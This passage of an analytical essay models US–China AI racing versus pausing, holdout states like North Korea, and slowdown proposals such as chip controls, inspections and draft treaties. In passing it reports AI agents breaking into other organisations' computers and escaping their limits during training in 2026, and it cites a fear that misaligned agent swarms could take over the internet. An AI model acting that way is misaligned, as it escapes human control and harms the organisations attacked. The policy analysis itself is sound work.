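If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning follows the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with Δ as the lead and 1/σ as *m*. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability. Suppose that *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the two states are level. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 81.8 per cent, but its victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if

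**0.5 > 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)**

which is true when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18.2 per cent chance of winning but still suffers if the rival loses control. Pausing is then better only if

**0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C > 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C**

which requires a *C* above about 8.9. The table shows one state's payoffs on either side of these limits.

| Cost of lost control | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Outcome |
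|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| C = 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust game |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Even in the trust game, whether a state should pause depends heavily on the value of *C*. When *C* is 4, a state should pause if it is at least 31 per cent sure that its rival will, but when *C* is 2, it must be at least 79 per cent sure.

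Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 97.1 per cent of the time. Racing would raise this to 99.3 per cent but add a 15 per cent risk of losing control, so the leader pauses at any positive value of *C*. Racing more than quadruples the laggard's chance of winning, from 0.7 per cent to 2.9 per cent, so the laggard races unless *C* is above about 4.1.

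Under the earlier made-up assumption that full precautions would add a year, a gap of 0.5 is six months, a little less than the American lead over China. Going by the model, the United States could then pause without any promise from China. But this depends on σ, which nobody has measured. If σ is 0.2, the leader still pauses, but the laggard's chance of winning by racing rises to about 15 per cent, which may be more than an American president would accept.

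### The most willing and the least able

North Korea is much further behind than 0.5, but in this model that hardly affects its willingness to race. Even a state with almost no chance of winning will race unless *C* is above about 4.2. Its carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so racing adds very little risk of catastrophe, and it gives up nothing by racing.

North Korea would have to buy chips and electricity with money it could spend on missiles, and racing might provoke an attack. These drawbacks could easily outweigh a tiny chance of success. But its rulers might have an unusually low *C*. If they consider the fall of their regime as bad as the end of humanity, *C* is zero for them, and warnings about loss of control will not persuade them to stop. A state like North Korea may therefore be the most willing to race despite being the least able to win.

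A leader gains little by speeding up when a laggard races. With a gap of 0.5, a laggard that races while the leader pauses has a 2.5 per cent chance of a safe victory, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4 per cent. If the leader races too, the laggard's chance of a safe victory falls to 0.6 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe rises to 15 per cent. The benefit to the leader would be even smaller against a laggard as far behind as North Korea. Theft could change this by closing the gap in a day, leaving the two states nearly level.

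Roussel and colleagues also assume in their model that the race ends when somebody wins. They acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, and that the loser's carelessness would then matter too. A leading state that paused would still have to stop North Korea from building superintelligence later.

### What the 15 per cent assumes

No survey produced the 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues describe as an evidence-based estimate. They cite median estimates of around 5 per cent for human extinction, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. An older survey gave a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad result. Fifteen per cent lies within this range, but so do 10 and 25. The respondents were also estimating the danger from AI in general, not the extra danger from racing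 instead of pausing.

The same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a state that accepts a 15 per cent risk gets 0.15 of extra capability. Danger and speed need not be linked in this way. The table shows how the range of *C* that produces a trust game between two evenly matched states would change at other levels of risk. Both states race if *C* is below the range and pause if it is above.

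| Risk from racing | If speed gained changes with the risk | If speed gained stays at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 to 5.2 | 6.8 to 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 to 8.9 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 to 21 | 0.3 to 3.1 |

If states race at the same speed however great the danger, reassurance can work on a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent only if that government thinks a catastrophe would be nearly seven times as bad as a safe win would be good. An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely could therefore reject a pause without a mistake in reasoning. An appeal to trust would not change that official's mind, but evidence about the risk could.

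A pause in this model is also more attractive than many real pauses would be, because both states keep developing superintelligence with full precautions and one of them eventually builds it safely. Under an indefinite ban, neither state would get superintelligence, and a short pause would not guarantee that it was safe.

States also choose only once in the model, although real governments can watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival, so a pause might break down just as the technology came within reach. They also expect that adding more players would shrink the range in which a pause is rational. Their model leaves out domestic politics, such as a president facing an election who cares more about the next two years than the next twenty.

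They argue that states are moving towards a pause because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes experts' warnings in 2023, opinion polls, that year's international declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since moved the other way under Trump, who does not share the fear of losing control. The relevant *C* is the one that decision-makers perceive, and it can fall as well as rise.

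### Keeping pace with safety

Governments and companies can slow AI development without stopping it completely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can each choose any speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger in the model as long as neither company's AI is more capable than safety research can handle. Once the more advanced AI exceeds that level, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. The risk may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety research.

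A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and α and β measure the strength of these two effects. Racing makes a company's profits grow faster but exposes it to the shared danger. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does, which is a fraction *g* of top speed. The outcome depends on the danger from racing, expressed as a yearly hazard.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing.
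- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company racing at top speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year, that an equally fast rival lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety research moves half as fast as the companies can. The limits are then 5 and 10 per cent a year. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow an extra 5 per cent a year, so a hazard below 5 per cent is worth accepting. A company that slows down alone gives up 10 per cent a year of growth while its rival keeps racing, so it slows down alone only if the hazard is above 10 per cent. Between these limits, each company does what it expects the other to do, as in a trust game. If safety research moved at 80 per cent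 of top speed, the limits would fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because racing would gain the companies less.

When one company is ahead, it will wait for the other to catch up before they slow down together, but only if capability has not gone too far beyond safety. If it has, waiting would mean years of lost growth while the danger continues, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Two companies that want to slow down therefore have a reason to do it early.

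Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking companies, and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The model has no final prize and no decisive strategic advantage, so it leaves out the main reason governments give for racing. A company that loses its lead earns less, but a state may fear losing its independence, so an American president would find it much harder than a chief executive to wait while a rival caught up.

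### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Pacing between the two limits depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models secret for a fixed time before releasing them. A company that cheats can build a lead during that time and keep it even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a year of undetected racing gives the cheater a lead of half a year's work.

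If the companies in the invented example above also discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and the hazard does not depend on how far capability has run ahead, the formula gives the longest period of secrecy under which pacing can still hold.

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest delay before a cheat is discovered |
|---|---|
| 6% | About 11 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 3.5 years |
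| 10% or more | Any delay |

The more dangerous both sides think a race would be, the more secrecy they can tolerate and still hold back. If they put the danger at only 5 per cent, even a short delay in seeing each other's progress would end their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. But a government would find it harder to accept a rival's inspectors in its most sensitive laboratories. Katzke and Futerman cite research on why arms control is rare, which found that inspections open enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. They think this problem would be manageable for superintelligence as long as a project needs huge, visible data centres.

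Secrecy could also be more dangerous than the model implies. Fudenberg and Koh assume that AI creates risk only once a company has released it, but in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race in which all competitors share the danger but only the winner gets a large prize. In what it calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect a net loss from doing so. A nation there prefers a slim chance of winning and surviving to coming second, which it regards as certain doom. It would have much less reason to take that gamble if the follower kept its independence, as Fearon expects of states with secure nuclear weapons.

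The same model also suggests that inspections slow a race during the years of research but make its final stage less stable. While AGI is far off, a state that cheats has little chance of building it before others respond. When AGI is close, a head start of a few weeks may be enough, and a government that has kept an agreement for years may break it because it fears that its rival is about to.

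## Whether a slowdown can hold if one hostile state stays out

Even if the United States and China kept an agreement to slow down, it would not bind other countries. A holdout such as North Korea might carry on at full speed and build superintelligence first, helped by the restraint of more careful countries.

This objection combines the claim that the holdout would overtake the leaders during a slowdown with the claim that it would eventually reach the same dangerous capability, even if others got there first. The second can be true without the first, as when North Korea became a nuclear power without ever overtaking the United States.

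### How long a holdout needs

We can measure every distance in years of work at the leading companies' normal pace. The leaders' pace during the slowdown is *g* and the holdout's is *h*, where 1 is the normal pace and 0 is a complete stop.

**Time until the holdout overtakes = gap ÷ (h − g)**

**Time until it reaches the dangerous level = (gap + leaders' distance from that level) ÷ h**

If the leaders stop and the holdout works at the leaders' normal pace, the time it takes to overtake them exactly equals their lead in years of normal work. A slowdown is therefore safe from a holdout for roughly as long as the holdout needs to catch up. A holdout that moves no faster than the leaders never overtakes them. The table puts the dangerous level three years of normal work beyond the leaders' present level. That distance and the paces are invented.

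| Case | Gap | g | h | Overtakes after | Reaches dangerous level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival, leaders stop | 6.5 months | 0 | 1 | 6.5 months | 3.5 years |
| Close rival, leaders at half pace | 6.5 months | 0.5 | 1 | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| Close rival slows too | 6.5 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | 7.1 years |
| Distant holdout, leaders stop | 7 years | 0 | 0.5 | 14 years | 20 years |
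| Distant holdout steals the leaders' model | None | 0 | 0.5 | At once | 6 years |

If China were the holdout, the United States would have little lead to spare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the American lead is only about six and a half months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's November estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

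ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead, because Chinese developers would lose some of the American work they learn from. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to copy. The gap would stay about the same or even widen. But holding models back would not slow their development, so it would do little about accidents during training, which is when some of the AI agents escaped their limits in 2026.

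Cutting the compute that companies may use would slow development but also shorten America's lead over China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth about thirteen months, not counting what Chinese companies gain by copying. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which means the same cut would shorten the lead by four to seven months. The lead might survive such a cut, but losing seven months would erase it unless Chinese progress also slowed.

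North Korea is much further behind. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling three- to sixfold a year, it would be four to seven years before North Korea could train a model like Grok 4 within a year on a thousand of its old cards. If slower research reduced that rate to twofold, the wait would be about eleven years, and at one and a half times it would be about nineteen. An agreement that slows research in America and China therefore also slows a holdout that depends on their results.

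Theft could close the whole gap in a day (last row of the table). A published method would have a smaller effect. If it cut the compute needed tenfold, it would save North Korea about as much time as twenty months of a fourfold annual fall in that compute.

### What the proposals would limit

The people who want to slow AI down disagree about how much to slow it and how to treat states that stay out.

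Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists what he thinks these agreements might cover, from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He thinks each would need either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage.

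If a state will not cooperate, Amodei relies on keeping it behind. He would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and protect model weights. He expects this to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he worries that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If so, companies would have to slow down well before the lead had widened.

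As part of the plan, Amodei said in November that he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six of the waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time he hopes for. That would also exceed America's present lead, if each wait delayed progress by its full length and China did nothing similar. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during the waits.

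In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter sets no limit and does not call for a slowdown now. The limits, the inspections and the treatment of outsiders would depend on what that effort produced. The letter acknowledges that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories help build these systems, so their statement is a good reason not to assume that inspectors could already verify a treaty.

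AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sets out the terms:

- Members ban the rapid intelligence explosions that automated AI research could cause.
- Data centres that train leading models publish what they are doing, including their training methods.
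- Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- If the deal collapses, the chips added since it began are destroyed, for instance by switches that each side holds over the other's.

This would help North Korea by letting it read the training methods. It would still need the chips, and Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan assumes dangerous progress requires large data centres and scarce hardware. The switches could not stop a state whose chips lacked them, but a country that expected to share in the technology would have less reason to stay out. The AI Futures Project has since suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to begin with domestic regulation than to wait for a treaty.

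The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much shorter pause. If the United States were ahead, it would promise to stop frontier development for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. Governments would use that month to hold a convention and draft treaties. A month is shorter than the American lead over China, so no holdout could overtake the United States during the pause without stealing a model. But the treaties would still have to deal with any holdout afterwards.

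The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Members would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s. At 30 per cent of their top speed, sixteen H100s would need more than six years to reach the training limit, so a hidden group of chips that small could do little.

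A limit on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed fell fourfold a year, a permitted training run would match Grok 4 after about four and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, which is much harder to check than a building full of chips. It would deny chips to states that stay out and, as a last resort, let members use sabotage or force against a project about to produce superintelligence. By the draft's own account, the agreement would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets, but racing would be worse.

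### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about AI but have not come close to agreeing to any of these plans. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at holding China back. Trump also rejected a slowdown. After he met Xi later that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

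At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the hotline and urged the United States to seek further coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The hotline obliges neither country to slow down, but it could help against a holdout. If a North Korean AI attacked American computers through servers in China, Chinese officials could use it to say quickly that the attack was not theirs and help stop it.

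Amodei's two aims may conflict. North Korea appears to get its foreign chips through a supply network centred on China, so Chinese customs officers and police could do more than anyone else to keep advanced chips out of North Korea. But if the Chinese government sees chip controls as an attempt to hold China back, it has less reason to enforce similar controls on North Korea. The United States may have to decide whether a longer lead over China is worth more than Chinese help against everyone else.

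### Ways to keep a holdout behind

Chip controls are currently the most promising way to slow a holdout state, because very few companies can make advanced chips. How long they delay it depends on how quickly research reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of four each year, limiting a state to a tenth of the chips it wants delays it by about 1.7 years. If it falls by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the same limit delays the state by 5.7 years. Chip controls and limits on research therefore strengthen each other. However, chip controls would do little about chips the holdout already owned.

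Inspectors could count the chips in members' data centres, but North Korea would not let them in. Other governments would have to rely on spies, satellites and records of chip sales. Repeating Grok 4's training in a year would take 53,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. But if the number of chips needed fell fourfold each year, after three years the same job would take only about 830 chips and 1.2 megawatts of power, and satellites might find nothing unusual. A superintelligence would probably need far more compute than Grok 4, so searching for data centres would remain useful for longer in detecting an attempt to build one.

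Guarding model weights becomes more important as chips become less of an obstacle. Research results are harder to protect, because people remember what they have learned when they change jobs, and customers can learn from a model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that its measures have reduced what copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though Anthropic expects copiers to find ways round them. Resellers in China also offer access to American models through computers abroad.

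However, secrecy makes AI development less safe. *AI 2040* recommends publishing methods because this helps outside researchers find faults in them and makes cheating easier to notice. Governments might publish alignment work and keep the most efficient training methods secret, but a single discovery can improve both alignment and training efficiency.

Sanctions raise the price of chips and make it harder to spend stolen money. They have not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme, and they depend on other countries to enforce them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained.

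Inducements such as the fuel oil in the 1994 deal have worked for a time, but North Korea would be harder to persuade now. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. If Pyongyang fears an American superintelligence that could find its missiles, it might value an American agreement not to build one more than it values fuel. But it would benefit from that agreement without joining the slowdown, so members would have to reserve other benefits, such as supervised access to medical AI, for states that accepted inspections.

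A wealthy state that stayed out could be a greater problem than North Korea. If it had cheap energy, companies and researchers who disliked the rules might move there and take their methods with them, while few would move to North Korea. Countries in the agreement could refuse to sell it chips or to buy AI services from companies based there. It would have more to lose from such measures than North Korea, which already trades little with most of the world.

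Force would be the last resort. It carries the dangers of any attack on a nuclear power, and it would be less useful against a room of chips or a disk of stolen weights than against a large data centre.

### The case against relying on non-proliferation

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that non-proliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI. Only a few companies can afford to be the first to reach a new capability, but the price then falls until many others can too. To keep that capability from spreading, governments would have to control more and more ordinary computers. She calls the time before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants societies to use it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them and getting better at detecting disease outbreaks.

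Rendall and colleagues also cite her as one of those who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. If that is right, it weakens the case for racing as much as the case for a slowdown that depends on keeping secrets.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should track advanced chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, and keep both chips and model weights away from rogue actors. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, even though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. A non-proliferation agreement can therefore do much to limit the spread of weapons without every state taking part.

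The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in two respects. The computing power needed to build an AI of a given ability seems to fall about fourfold every year, while the amount of plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate. And the world has survived a few nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty because other countries could deter them, whereas one uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, wherever it was built.

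Toner's argument is most convincing for dangers that people can defend against. A hospital that has patched its software is safer from a North Korean hacker with last year's AI. Preparation is less reassuring against a superintelligence that has escaped control, because nobody knows what would stop it. Delaying the spread of AI is also compatible with preparing for it, and neither requires anyone to build superintelligence sooner. If chip controls delay North Korea by two years, hospitals and software companies have two more years to prepare.

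Supporters of racing can reply that a superintelligence under American control might be the best defence, since it could find flaws and design vaccines faster than people. That is a serious argument against an indefinite ban, which would have to stop every holdout from building superintelligence for ever, even as it became easier to build. A slowdown of a year or two only has to hold until the safety work is done. If North Korea needs at least four years even to match a 2025 model, it is unlikely to interrupt that work without stealing a better model.

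### Whether slowing down uses up the margin against cheats

A supporter of a fast lead could accept all this about North Korea and still object that the lead protects against countries that cheat on a slowdown. Suppose the United States leads China by six and a half months when China secretly returns to full speed. Inspectors take three months to notice, and American companies take two more to respond. The United States would still be ahead after those five months. But if it had already lost four months of its lead to a pause that China did not match, only two and a half would remain, and China could be ahead before the response had any effect.

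This is a good argument against a long pause that a close rival has not joined, but a weaker one against a slowdown that both accept. If each side works at half pace, the gap stays the same. If China then cheats and returns to full pace while the United States continues at half, China needs thirteen months to catch up. Detection and response take five of those months, which leaves eight. The Americans could also keep their chips and engineers so they can speed up again quickly. Close to an intelligence explosion, however, inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster.

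Supporters of a fast lead may prefer to build a larger lead, like the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for, before using any of it. But building it means continuing to race. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window" and give it a reason to act while it still can.

The United States and China could spend a year or two on safety and still be years ahead of North Korea, as long as they guarded their models.
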